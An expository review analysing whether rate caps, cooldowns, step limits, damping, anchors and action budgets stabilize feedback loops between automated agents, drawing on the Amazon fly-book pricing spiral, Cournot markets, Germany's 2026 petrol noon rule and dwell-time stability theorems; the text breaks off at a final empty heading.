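# Whether rate caps can stabilize high-gain feedback loops between agents

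## Loop gain, action rate and the controls compared

A feedback loop between agents arises when each agent responds to what the others have just done. The agents may be people, firms or programs. For example, two online sellers form a loop if each uses software that sets prices in response to the other's. A loop can escalate even if every agent follows a sensible rule, because each reaction sets off the next. A common remedy is a rate cap, which limits how many actions an agent may take in a given period. If actions must be evenly spaced, a cap of twelve an hour means at least five minutes between actions.

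Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, built a small loop of this kind on a mobile-network test-bed. One program protects the response time of a group of users by enlarging that group's share of the radio capacity. Another saves energy by cutting the total capacity whenever part of it is idle. Neither program can observe the other. A larger share leaves more capacity idle, so the energy program cuts the total. The cut slows the traffic, so the first program enlarges the share again.

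In one round, each agent acts once in response to the others' latest actions. The loop gain, g, is the factor by which one round multiplies a deviation from equilibrium, the state in which no agent has a reason to move. When two agents act in turn, the gain is the product of their reaction slopes. Suppose the energy program cuts the total by 1.2 units for each extra unit in the protected share, and the other program adds 1.25 units to the share for each unit cut. A share that starts one unit too high is then 1.5 units too high after one round, since (−1.2) × (−1.25) = +1.5. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the absolute value of this product, and in their analysis the equilibrium becomes unstable when that value exceeds one.

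### Growth per round and growth per hour

After n rounds a starting deviation x₀ has become x₀ · gⁿ. If the rounds are T apart, t/T of them fit into a time t, and the deviation at the end of that time is

x(t) = x₀ · g^(t/T).

A rate cap changes only T, the time per round. With a gain g of 1.5, the deviation passes a hundred times its starting size in the twelfth round. That takes twelve minutes at one round a minute and twelve hours at one round an hour, and the deviation goes through the same values in both cases. The growth rate per hour is (ln g)/T, so a longer T can make it arbitrarily small but cannot make it negative while g stays above one. The cap does not stop the loop, but twelve hours may be long enough for somebody to notice and switch the programs off, which is a real benefit.

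The cap also prolongs disturbances in loops that would settle on their own. With a gain of 0.5, a deviation falls below one per cent of its starting size in seven rounds, so slowing the loop from one round a minute to one an hour extends the disturbance from seven minutes to seven hours.

Pace and gain can vary independently in other fields too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI systems that help develop their successors, and finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) compares the gain of a misinformation loop to the basic reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom one case infects. The comparison is apt because an epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.5 grows whether one generation of cases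 takes two days or two weeks.

### Amplifying and overshooting loops

In an amplifying loop, the gain is above +1 and the deviation grows in the same direction each round. In an overshooting loop, the gain is below −1. The agents correct in the right direction but too far, so the deviation changes sign and grows each round. Here are four rounds of each, starting from a deviation of 10.

| Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
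|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +10 | +15 | +22.5 | +33.8 | +50.6 |
| −1.5 | +10 | −15 | +22.5 | −33.8 | +50.6 |

The textbook case of overshooting is the cobweb market, in which producers must fix their output one period before they sell it. If most of them expect the last price to hold, as Branch (2002) describes, a price slightly above its steady level leads to too much supply, the next price falls below that level, and the one after that rises above it. Whether the swings grow depends on the slope of supply relative to that of demand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sketches a version with AI shopping agents. A small price cut draws many of them to one seller, the surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, and the agents all switch to the next cheapest seller.

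A market of four firms in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce, can have a gain of exactly −1.5. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses such competition when the price falls linearly as total output rises. A firm's most profitable output then falls by half a unit for every unit its rivals add. If all four firms start 10 units above equilibrium, each faces rivals who are 30 units too high in total, so it moves to 15 units below equilibrium, then to 22.5 above. For n firms that all move at once, the gain is −(n − 1)/2, which agrees with the old result that two firms settle, three oscillate at a constant width and four or more are unstable.

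However, the swings cannot grow forever, because a firm's output cannot fall below zero. Liu and colleagues prove that with this floor the firms end either at the equilibrium or in a two-period cycle. The growth formula therefore describes a loop only near its equilibrium. Farther out, some hard limit stops the growth, and the loop may keep swinging indefinitely.

With more than two agents, a reaction matrix replaces the product of two slopes. It lists how far each agent moves for each unit by which each of the others deviates. Some patterns of deviation change only in size and sign from round to round, and the factor of change for such a pattern is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalue with the largest absolute value takes the place of g. The standard theorem, which *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) restates, is that the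 equilibrium is stable if that absolute value is below one and unstable if it is above one. In the market of four firms, the pattern in which all produce too much by the same amount has the eigenvalue −1.5. The pattern in which one firm produces too much and another equally too little has the eigenvalue +0.5, so it dies out.

### What each control changes

Designers use five controls besides rate caps, and these act on different parts of the formula. In the table, m is the gain before the control applies.

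| Control | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | At most so many actions per unit of time | The time between rounds, T |
| Cooldown | A wait after an action or an alarm, during which the agent ignores new triggers and does not store them | T, and the number of triggers that lead to an action |
| Step-size limit | No action may change the state by more than a fixed amount or percentage | The largest change per round |
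| Partial adjustment | Each action covers only a fixed fraction a of the way to the target | The gain, from m to 1 − a + a·m |
| Lower reaction weight | The agent's rule gives other agents' behaviour a weight w below one, and a fixed anchor, such as the agent's own cost, the rest | The gain, from m to w·m |
| Total budget | A limit on the total number of actions or total spending, whatever time they take | The number of rounds, n |

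Hashemi Natanzi and Tang combined a cooldown with other rules. They placed an arbiter between the two programs and the network, and it rejected any change to a quantity that had already changed within the last eight seconds. The program then had to observe the network again before making a new proposal. With the arbiter, the swing in total capacity fell from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, on a network of 51 blocks. This reduction can't be credited to the cooldown, because the arbiter also enforced hard limits on the state. Of the 548 proposals it rejected, 537 broke a hard limit and only 11 came too early. The trial was also small, with five runs for each arrangement, and it used simple rule-based programs and simulated radio.

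A step-size limit reduces the gain for large deviations but not for small ones. With a limit of 5 units per round and a gain of +1.5, a deviation of 10 grows linearly to 15, 20, 25 and 30, whereas without the limit it would reach 50.6 in the same four rounds. With the same limit and a gain of −1.5, a deviation of 12 shrinks to 7 and then 2, overshoots to −3, and then alternates between 2 and −3. The loop never settles, but the swing stays small. A percentage limit is looser because the permitted step grows with the state, so a price that may rise by 10 per cent per action can still grow geometrically.

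Lowering the reaction weight works on both kinds of loop. Halving it turns a gain of +1.5 into +0.75 and a gain of −1.5 into −0.75, and the deviation dies out in both cases. When two agents act in turn, only one of them needs to lower its weight, because the loop gain is a product. However, the agents may then settle at a different point, nearer to the anchor.

A total budget does not change the gain g, but it stops the loop after N rounds, so an initial deviation x₀ cannot grow beyond x₀ · g^N. Twelve rounds at a gain of 1.5 multiply a deviation by about 130, whether they take a minute or a year. A rate cap with no end date does not limit the total number of rounds.

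### Why partial adjustment cures only one kind of loop

Partial adjustment has a long history in models of competing firms. Karafyllis, Jiang and Athanasiou (2010), in *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games*, let each firm choose a mixture of its own past output and its best reply to what it expects of the others. To see the effect on the gain, start from a deviation x. A full reaction would carry the loop to m·x. Agents who cover only a fraction a of that distance arrive at

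x + a(m·x − x) = (1 − a + a·m)·x.

For the overshooting loop with m = −1.5 and a = 0.5, the new gain is −0.25, and a deviation of 10 shrinks to 0.04 in four rounds. Any fraction below 0.8 stabilizes this loop, and a fraction of 0.4 brings the gain to zero.

With m = +1.5, the same half-step gives +1.25. The formula is equivalent to 1 + a(m − 1), which stays above one for every positive a if m is above one. Smaller steps only spread the growth over more rounds. At a = 0.5, the deviation needs about 1.8 times as many rounds to reach any given size. In an amplifying loop, partial adjustment therefore only slows the growth, much as a rate cap does.

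The result is old and appears in largely unrelated fields. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) show that, for neural networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, some positive fraction stabilizes the loop if every eigenvalue has a real part below one. They call the underlying mathematics classical. In *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, Evans (2019) gives the economic counterpart for agents who re-estimate their forecasts from a growing record of data, so that each new observation moves them less than the last. Their forecasts converge if the feedback from forecasts to outcomes has a slope below +1, including steep negative slopes. Above +1, the probability of convergence is zero, even though the steps keep shrinking.

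Partial adjustment can stop overshooting, but it can also slow convergence. *Stabilizing Vector Approximate Message Passing with Circuit-Designed Lag-Lead Damping* (Akrout, 2026) studies an estimation algorithm whose two modules pass corrections back and forth and can overcorrect each other. Partial adjustment moves every eigenvalue in a straight line toward +1, which stabilizes the patterns that oscillate but slows the decay of those that were already dying out. In one of Akrout's examples, the best single adjustment fraction, 0.54, still left a largest eigenvalue of 0.92.

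Mathematically, a negative fraction can also stabilize the loop. For a class of equations in many-electron physics, *Stabilizing the parquet problem* (2026) prescribes a smaller damping parameter where the multiplier is below −1 and a parameter of the opposite sign where it is above +1. With m = +1.5 and a = −1, the gain is 0.5. Gievers, Eßlo and colleagues (2026), in *Instabilities in self-consistent diagrammatic approaches and how to cure them*, make this work by reversing only the unstable directions. Physicists can run a calculation this way, but a seller would have to raise its price whenever its rule recommends a cut, which few sellers would do.

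Partial adjustment and a lower reaction weight are both called "damping", but only a lower reaction weight can bring an amplifying loop back under control. It averages an agent's reaction with a fixed value, whereas partial adjustment uses the agent's own last position, which already contains the deviation.

### Assumptions behind the growth formula

A rate cap leaves the outcome unchanged if nothing recovers between actions. When a deviation shrinks on its own while the agents wait, the longer interval under a cap gives it more time to shrink.

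It also requires that longer waits leave the gain unchanged, but there is evidence that they can either steady a loop or destabilize it. The programs of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang act every five seconds on measurements that lag by an estimated seven, so a program may act again before it can measure the effect of its last action. A wait longer than the lag removes that source of overshoot, which is why the cooldown lasted eight seconds. But a wait can also delay the response that restrains a loop. In the simulations in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), lengthening that delay raised the share of runs that ended in runaway from 10 to 72 per cent. The order of moves also matters. Liu and colleagues note that Cournot firms reach equilibrium when they adjust in turn, so a cap that happens to stagger the agents could stabilize a loop that would be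 unstable if they moved together.

Finally, the growing quantity must be something other than the rate of action. If each message provokes more than one reply, the growing quantity is the message rate itself, and a cap of a hundred messages an hour holds it at a hundred whatever the gain, although unsent messages may pile up in a queue.

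## Automated sellers that price against each other

In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory found the listings while trying to buy the book, and that one seller, profnath, was asking $1,730,045.91. The other, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011).

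Eisen worked out both rules by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own a copy. Because it had a long record of good customer ratings, it could list another seller's copy at a higher price and buy that copy once an order came in.

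The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268. Neither rule contains a cost or any other fixed amount, so the only equilibrium is a price of zero, and the whole price is a deviation from it. The price grows by 26.8 per cent a round. Profnath's undercutting barely slowed this growth. To bring the product below one, profnath would have had to charge more than 21.3 per cent less than bordeebook.

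The growth formula closely reproduces the recorded prices. Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give $3,536,675, and Eisen saw the more expensive copy listed at $3,536,675.57 at the end of his second day. Ten rounds give $23,698,697, which is $41 above the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. Rounding alone could explain a much larger gap, since Profnath's factor has only four decimals. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which quotes CNN, dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which also fits ten rounds at about one a day.

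On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing, as Wired does, and profnath's price did move first. But lowering the price did not change the loop's gain, so with both rules still running, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak after another 51 rounds, in early June. To prevent that, somebody had to change or switch off at least one of the rules.

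### How long the price takes to reach a given level

To find the time that a loop needs to carry a price from x₀ to some threshold X, solve the growth formula for t:

t = T · ln(X/x₀) / ln g.

Eisen did not see the beginning of the loop, so we have to assume a starting price. We use $100, which is close to what profnath charged after the correction. The peak is about 237,000 times as high. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio (12.38) by the natural logarithm of the gain (0.238) gives about 52 rounds. That is 52 minutes at one round a minute, 52 days at one a day, and a year at one a week. At the daily pace, the loop would have started in late February, and both sellers would have overlooked it for six weeks before Eisen's laboratory came across it.

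The time to reach a threshold price is proportional to T but grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. If the seller sets an alarm at a tenth of some price, it goes off just under ten rounds before the loop reaches that price, whether that is a thousand dollars or a billion. Changes in the gain affect the time most when the gain is close to one. Had bordeebook added 5 per cent to profnath's price instead of 27, the climb from $100 would have taken 263 rounds, and with 1 per cent it would have taken 1,500.

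The extra time helps only if someone checks the price often enough. The price grows by a factor of g^(C/T) between two inspections a time C apart. A seller who checks every morning finds the price up by 27 per cent if a round takes a day, but 301 times as high as the morning before if a round takes an hour. A rate cap can therefore make a daily check an effective safeguard. In the Amazon case, the loop already ran at about one round a day, slow enough for such a check, but apparently neither seller made one for at least ten days.

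### The same loop under other controls

Suppose the price starts at $100 again, profnath keeps undercutting by its usual 0.17 per cent, and bordeebook adds one control to its rule. The figures in the table are calculations from Eisen's two factors, not observations. The third column shows how many rounds bordeebook's price takes to reach the historical peak of $23.7 million.

| Control on bordeebook's price | Gain | Rounds to the peak | Long-run price |
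|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a rate cap | 1.268 | about 52 | No limit |
| Partial adjustment, half-way | 1.134 | about 98 | No limit |
| Step-size limit of 5 per cent | 1.05 while the limit binds | about 254 | No limit |
| Step-size limit of $10 | Linear growth | about 2.37 million | No limit |
| Half weight on a $100 anchor | 0.634 | Never | About $137 |
| Price ceiling of $1,000 | 1.268 below the ceiling | Never | $1,000 |
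| Total budget of ten rounds | 1.268 until the budget runs out | Never | $1,078 |

A cooldown belongs in the first row with the rate cap because it only delays bordeebook's reaction. It discards triggers that arrive during the wait, but the trigger here is profnath's price, which is still on the web page when the wait ends.

If Bordeebook moves its price only halfway to its target each round, the price takes nearly twice as many rounds to reach a given level, as expected in an amplifying loop. Bordeebook could get the same delay more simply by repricing every 45 hours instead of every 24.

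The 5 per cent limit does more, because bordeebook's rule would otherwise raise its price by nearly 27 per cent each time. At one round a day, the climb takes about eight months instead of seven weeks. However, if the limit also applies to cuts, it slows the correction. From the peak, bordeebook would need 236 daily cuts of 5 per cent to return to $134.97, which in reality took about a day. The limit should therefore apply only to increases in this loop, but to cuts in a price war that drives prices towards zero.

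With a $10 limit on each step, the price rises by $10 a round and reaches $620 after 52 rounds. The price still has no upper limit, but reaching the peak would take about 6,500 years at one round a day, or 27 days at one round a second. A rate cap is much more useful combined with this limit than alone. If each step is at most $10 and there is one step a day, the price cannot rise by more than $10 a day, whatever the gain. However, someone has to choose the limit separately for each product, since $10 is a big step for a paperback and a negligible one for a car.

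The anchor is the only control in the table that brings the gain below one. With it, Bordeebook charges the average of $100 and 1.270589 times profnath's price. Starting from $100, the price comes within a dollar of the new equilibrium of $137 after eight rounds. The price also recovers from extremes without further intervention. If somebody had added the anchor at the peak of $23.7 million, the price would have fallen to within a dollar of $137 in 38 rounds.

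A weight of one half on the rival's price is lower than stability requires, since any weight below 0.788 brings the loop's gain under one. But the price at which the loop settles rises steeply as the weight approaches that limit, from $268 at a weight of 0.7 to about $2,070 at 0.78. The loop is stable at both weights, but no buyer would pay $2,070 for a $100 book.

The anchor must also be independent of the loop. A seller's own cost, the natural choice, may not be. If Eisen is right about bordeebook, its cost of supplying the book was whatever profnath charged, so a rule anchored to that cost would still have followed profnath's price. The publisher's last list price, or the price at which a copy last sold, would have been a better anchor.

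Eisen remarks that neither algorithm had a "built-in sanity check", and a price ceiling is the simplest one. A $1,000 ceiling doesn't change the gain, so the price climbs as fast as before, reaches $1,000 in the tenth round and stays there. The ceiling in effect becomes the price, and the seller has to choose it with that in mind. A ceiling for one seller is enough to stop both. If only profnath had the $1,000 ceiling, bordeebook would stop at $1,270.59. But the ceiling has to be a fixed amount or come from outside the loop. A ceiling at one and a half times the average price of the two new copies would have risen with their prices and never stopped either seller.

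The total budget gives a similar result. Ten rounds multiply the price by 10.8, and then the program has to wait until a person approves more. This works well for a book that rarely sells, but a shop with good reasons to change prices often would use up its ten rounds quickly.

### Limits on price changes as a competition policy

Economists have proposed two of these controls, limits on how often firms change prices and limits on how they react to rivals, for a different purpose. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) observe that some online retailers have technology that lets them change prices more often than their competitors and respond to competitors automatically. They model firms that reprice at different frequencies and choose pricing rules that depend on rivals' prices. Simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices without collusion, spread prices further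 apart, and make the price effects of mergers worse. In a letter to the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, MacKay and Brown attribute the higher prices to firms' ability to choose how often they reprice and to commit in advance to an automated rule.

A textbook calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how speed alone can raise prices. Two shops have no costs, and each sells 120 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. The most profitable price for either shop is then $30 plus a quarter of the rival's price. If both set their prices at the same time, both charge $40.

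The second shop now reprices immediately after the first, which cannot change its price again that day. The first shop knows that the second will follow part of any increase, so it loses fewer customers by raising its price than it did before. Its best price rises to $42.86. The second shop then charges $40.71. Both earn more than they did at $40, and the second earns more than the first. Customers pay more at both shops, even though the shops have made no agreement.

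The feedback loop in this market is stable. Each shop changes its price by 25 cents for every dollar the other shop changes its own, so the loop gain is 1/16 and a deviation practically disappears within two rounds. The harm lies in the level at which prices settle. A regulator can have good reason to object to a stable loop if its equilibrium is unfair.

Most legal scholarship on pricing algorithms has dealt with collusion, but if algorithms can raise prices without it, antitrust law does not reach the problem. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) therefore proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. One rule would limit how often a firm may change its prices, and another would bar algorithms that use rivals' prices as an input.

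In the two-shop example, either rule solves the problem. If both shops must set their prices once a day at the same hour, the second shop loses its advantage and both charge $40 again. The same happens if the second shop may change its price at any time but may not base it on the first shop's price, as long as it doesn't find an indirect way to follow that price.

A limit of one price change a day would have left the Amazon loop's gain at 1.268 and barely changed its timing, because each seller was already repricing about once a day. A ban on using rivals' prices would have reduced the gain to zero, even if it had applied to only one of the two sellers.

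But the ban would also have stopped profnath from undercutting bordeebook, and undercutting is how prices come down in an ordinary market. The ban is also harder to enforce than a limit on how often prices change. A firm can infer a good deal about its rivals' prices from its own sales, and an inspector would have to examine the algorithm to find out what it uses. To enforce a frequency limit, the inspector needs only a timestamped record of price changes.

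### Germany's noon rule for petrol stations

The petrol market offers a field test of such limits. In Victoria, Australia, petrol retailers have until 2 p.m. to set their price for the following day, according to the Wangaratta Chronicle's *Price caps introduced in attempt to stop rip-offs*. Germany adopted a looser rule on 1 April 2026, after war in Iran had driven up the price of oil. A station may raise its prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them as often as it likes. According to a Bundestag document on the bill, the freedom to cut is meant to preserve price competition. *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise* (Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2026) describes the law as an adoption of the Austrian model, which dates from 2011.

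Before the reform, German petrol prices moved in Edgeworth cycles, in which stations undercut one another in small steps until hardly any margin is left. Then one station raises its price sharply, the others follow, and the undercutting begins again. Prices stay between the stations' costs and the most that drivers will pay, but they never settle.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, studied the rule's effect using records of virtually every price change at about 15,000 stations. In the years after 2013, the number of price cycles per day had risen from one to seven or eight, and stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day. The cycles continued after the reform, but their number fell back to one a day, the most the law permits because every cycle needs a price increase.

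The increases also appear to have become larger. The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a quarterly report by Germany's competition authority, puts the average jump at noon at 7.3 per cent. That is about 14 cents on a litre of standard petrol at June's average price of €1.93. Almost 80 per cent of the increase is gone by six in the evening, and petrol is cheapest again just before the next noon. Martin Richter's *Prognose der Auswirkungen der geplanten 12h-Spritpreis-Regel* (2026), written for a price-comparison site before the reform, put the earlier daily swing at roughly 9 cents and predicted a swing of more than 28 cents under the new rule. The actual increase was far smaller than predicted, and the 9-cent baseline comes from a single website, so the comparison is rough.

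The jump is probably larger because a station that can't raise its price again until the following noon has to allow for a full day of undercutting and anything else that might happen in that time. If it could raise its price again in three hours, it would need to allow only for those three hours. The Bundeskartellamt reports a related effect at the end of June, when a temporary fuel tax cut expired. Petrol rose by 9.6 cents from 30 June to 1 July, and by 16.9 cents from 28 June to 1 July. The authority's data suggest that stations raised prices early partly because of the noon rule.

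The German stations responded to a longer wait with larger price steps. In an amplifying loop, a similar response to a rate cap would raise the gain per round and use up part of the delay that the cap was supposed to provide. We can't estimate how much of the delay would be lost from the petrol data, because petrol prices were not growing without limit.

The effect on prices was disappointing. Jung and colleagues compared retail margins (pump prices without tax minus wholesale prices) before and after 1 April. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. Margins were lower from four in the morning until noon and higher from noon to midnight. The effect was stronger at small and independent stations than at the big brands, and stronger in the south of the country than in the east.

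These numbers warrant caution because the comparison covers a 28-day window in the middle of an oil crisis and has no group of comparable stations outside the rule. Other changes in the same weeks could have moved the margins, and the effect weakened over time. Diesel also shows no clear effect, which is puzzling if the rule itself raised margins. The Austrian evidence that Jung and colleagues review is also inconclusive, even though Austria gives stations an additional reason to compete by publishing only the prices of the cheaper half. The safest reading is that the German rule made prices easier to predict and that nobody has shown that it lowered them.

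Compliance was good by comparison. About 2.1 per cent of the price changes that stations reported in the second quarter were increases at a forbidden time, and seven out of eight of those fell within ten minutes of noon. The authority could count violations precisely because stations already had to report every change to it, which supports the argument that limits on frequency are relatively easy to enforce.

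These rules are meant to affect the level and clarity of prices, not to prevent divergence, so whether they made petrol cheaper doesn't show whether they could slow or stop a runaway loop. If Amazon had had the noon rule, both booksellers would have had to raise their prices at the same moment, and neither could have reacted to the other's increase until the next day. A full exchange of reactions would have taken two days instead of one, and the climb from $100 to $23.7 million would have taken about 104 days instead of 52.

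By September 2026, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) had reported that the noon rule had not brought the hoped-for lower prices, and dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) had described growing opposition and an initiative by the state of Schleswig-Holstein. In December the German cabinet turned to a ceiling on the price itself. dpa-AFX's *Regeln beim Spritpreisdeckel werden verschärft* (2026) reports that the government plans to calculate a maximum price every working day from the fuel's purchase cost plus a margin for the station. The ceiling still needed parliamentary approval to start in January 2027.

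This kind of ceiling meets the condition illustrated by the booksellers' loop, because it depends on wholesale costs and not on other stations' prices. Setting it at the right level is difficult. The association of independent petrol stations says the planned margins are too low for its members. Katherina Reiche, the economics minister, concedes that a low price helps nobody if the station has closed, and the plan lets the states set different ceilings where supply is at risk. Bordeebook would have faced the same problem if it really had no copy of the book. With a ceiling of $400 and profnath asking $500, it would have lost $100 on every order.

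## When a minimum interval between actions is enough

A rate cap can stabilize an amplifying loop if the quantity the agents act on drifts back towards normal when nobody acts, and if the cap makes the agents wait long enough. Many quantities recover this way. A queue of jobs empties, a hot machine cools, and buyers return after a sudden fall in a share price. By contrast, the price of a book on a web page stays where the seller left it.

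Suppose that a deviation x shrinks at a rate c while nobody acts, so that a fraction e^(−cT) of it remains after a time T. An action then multiplies the remainder by g. Over one interval, x becomes

x · g · e^(−cT),

which is smaller than x only if

T > ln(g)/c.

The condition is easier to picture with the half-life H, the time a deviation takes to halve by itself, than with c. Since c = (ln 2)/H, the condition becomes T > H · log₂(g). The agents must wait longer than one half-life between actions if each action doubles the deviation, and longer than two if each action quadruples it. For an overshooting loop, the rule uses the absolute value of g.

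A loop could have the booksellers' gain of 1.268 but run in a market where a deviation halves every hour. The base-2 logarithm of 1.268 is 0.343, so T must exceed 0.343 hours, or about 21 minutes, for deviations to shrink. The table shows how a deviation of 10 changes when T is below and above that threshold.

| Time between actions | Factor per interval | Deviation after six hours |
|---|---|---|
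| 10 minutes | 1.13 | about 800 |
| 20 minutes | 1.01 | 11.2 |
| 30 minutes | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 60 minutes | 0.63 | 0.65 |

To apply the rule, a designer needs a better estimate of the half-life than of the gain. An interval of two half-lives is safe for any gain below four, so a rough bound on the gain is enough. But if recovery is three times slower than assumed, the interval has to be three times as long. The half-life is also easier to measure, because the designer can pause the agents and watch the recovery.

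### Average dwell time and short bursts

The general form of this rule comes from control theory. In *On Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems* (2005), Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel analysed systems that change smoothly except for jumps at certain moments. They extended the analysis in *Lyapunov Conditions for the Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems* (2008). In a loop between agents, the jumps are the actions and the smooth change is the recovery.

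The theorem needs a single number V that measures how far the system is from equilibrium, known as a Lyapunov function. Between jumps, V must fall at a rate of at least c, and no jump may multiply it by more than g. The system is then stable if the number of jumps n in every time window of length t satisfies

n ≤ b + t/τ, with τ > ln(g)/c.

This is the average dwell-time condition, which Hespanha and Morse introduced in 1999 for systems that switch between several modes of operation. If the constant b is one, any two actions must be at least τ apart. A larger b allows bursts of several actions in quick succession, provided that the agents keep to the average in the long run.

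The burst allowance b does not change the threshold for τ, but a burst can temporarily multiply the deviation by up to g^b, which is nearly eleven for a gain g of 1.268 and an allowance of ten. Software can enforce the condition with a token bucket, in which an agent receives one permit every τ, saves up to b of them and uses one per action.

For a single quantity with proportional recovery, the timing of actions makes no difference to the final result. *Dwell-Time Conditions for Robust Stability of Impulsive Systems* (Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko, 2012) gives the exact solution, which in the notation used here is x₀ · gⁿ · e^(−ct) and includes the number of actions but not their times. In the example with a half-life of one hour, two actions an hour reduce a deviation of 10 to 8.0. If both come at the start of the hour, the deviation first jumps to 16.1, but if they are half an hour apart,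 it never exceeds 12.7. Three actions an hour make the deviation grow by 2 per cent an hour, however they are spaced.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel prove that their systems return to equilibrium and are also input-to-state stable, which means that bounded outside disturbances can cause only bounded deviations, but the bound can be large when the interval is close to the threshold. If outside events add one unit to the deviation in every round, the deviation levels off at about 2.7 units with an interval of an hour, at 9.7 with half an hour and at roughly 200 with 21 minutes. A designer should therefore set the interval well above the threshold.

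### Why a total budget differs from a rate cap

If nothing recovers between actions, c is zero and no minimum interval is long enough to stabilize the loop. Only a budget on the total number of actions can then bound the deviation, because an interval limits only the pace of actions. With a gain of 1.268, a budget of 19 actions keeps the deviation below 100 times its starting size.

Because the budget does not undo earlier growth, the deviation returns to normal after the budget runs out only if the system recovers on its own. Otherwise, it stays where the last action left it until somebody resets the system. In the example, agents who act every ten minutes with a budget of 36 actions drive the deviation from 10 to about 800 in six hours, and it takes a little over six more hours to fall back to 10.

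Neither control works if the deviation grows by itself and the actions enlarge it further, because it keeps growing even after the actions stop. Hespanha and colleagues find that no schedule of jumps can satisfy their condition when neither the jumps nor the smooth change reduces V.

Software often lacks a total budget. In a scan of 6,549 projects built on language-model agents, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found loops without a reliable end in 47. Missing limits on retries, repeated tool calls or the number of turns in a conversation between agents accounted for 69 per cent of the failures. A rate cap would reduce the hourly cost of such a loop, but the loop would still run until somebody noticed.

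### Many agents under separate caps

The interval T in the rule separates any two actions, whoever takes them. Most caps apply to each agent separately, so the combined rate rises with the number of agents. If N agents share one deviation and each action multiplies it by g, each agent must wait

T > N · ln(g)/c

between its own actions. With 100 agents, a gain of 1.268 and a half-life of one hour, that is about 34 hours instead of 21 minutes. If each of the 100 acted every 21 minutes, the deviation would grow more than ten-billion-fold in that time, or rather, it would run into some hard limit almost at once.

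If each agent has its own cap, the permitted total grows as more agents join. A cap per agent is also easy to evade, since an operator who wants to act twice as often can run two agents. A cap on the combined number of actions avoids both problems, but somebody has to count everyone's actions. A trading venue or a platform can do this, but a single agent usually can't.

The proportional rule applies when the agents act one after another and each reacts in full to a deviation that the previous agent has enlarged. If all 100 act at the same moment on the same reading, their reactions add up instead of compounding. Each adds 26.8 per cent of the original deviation, so the combined factor is 27.8 and an interval of 4.8 hours between rounds is enough. If the 100 agents split a single agent's reaction between them, so that each adds only 0.268 per cent, an interval of 23 minutes between each agent's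 actions is enough. A regulator setting a cap therefore has to know whether new agents add to the total reaction or share it.

### When actions hold a system together

The condition reverses when a system diverges on its own and the actions correct it. If a deviation doubles every hour and each correction halves it, the corrections must come more often than once an hour on average. If each correction removes 90 per cent of the deviation, the average gap must be shorter than about 3.3 hours. Hespanha and colleagues call this a reverse average dwell-time condition. It allows an occasional long gap, just as the ordinary condition allows an occasional burst of actions.

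A uniform cap can therefore destabilize a system that was stable without it. Suppose ten agents each multiply a shared deviation by 1.268 once an hour, while one correcting agent halves it every ten minutes. Nothing else reduces the deviation. In one hour, the ten agents multiply it by about 10.7 and the six corrections divide it by 64, so it shrinks to about a sixth of its size. If a rule then limits every agent to one action an hour, the ten agents already comply, but the correcting agent loses five of its six actions, and the deviation grows more than fivefold every hour.

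Exempting corrections from the cap works only if someone can tell a correction from an amplifying action in advance and the correcting agent has up-to-date information.

Frequent corrections are also dangerous when they rely on old information. Suppose an agent subtracts half of the deviation shown in an hour-old reading. If it acts three times in quick succession, it subtracts half of the same deviation each time and overshoots. Zhang and Braverman (2022), in *Time-Delay Systems with Delayed Impulses*, show that delayed corrections must be neither too rare nor too frequent. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) studies a similar problem among language-model agents whose claims are checked late, though its analysis is exact only for an assumed linear model.

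Delay also means that amplifying actions must be further apart. An agent that adds 26.8 per cent of an hour-old deviation, which has since halved, adds about 54 per cent of the current one. By Zhang and Braverman's formula, 37 minutes between actions is then enough, compared with 21 minutes for an agent with current information.

### What the theorem assumes

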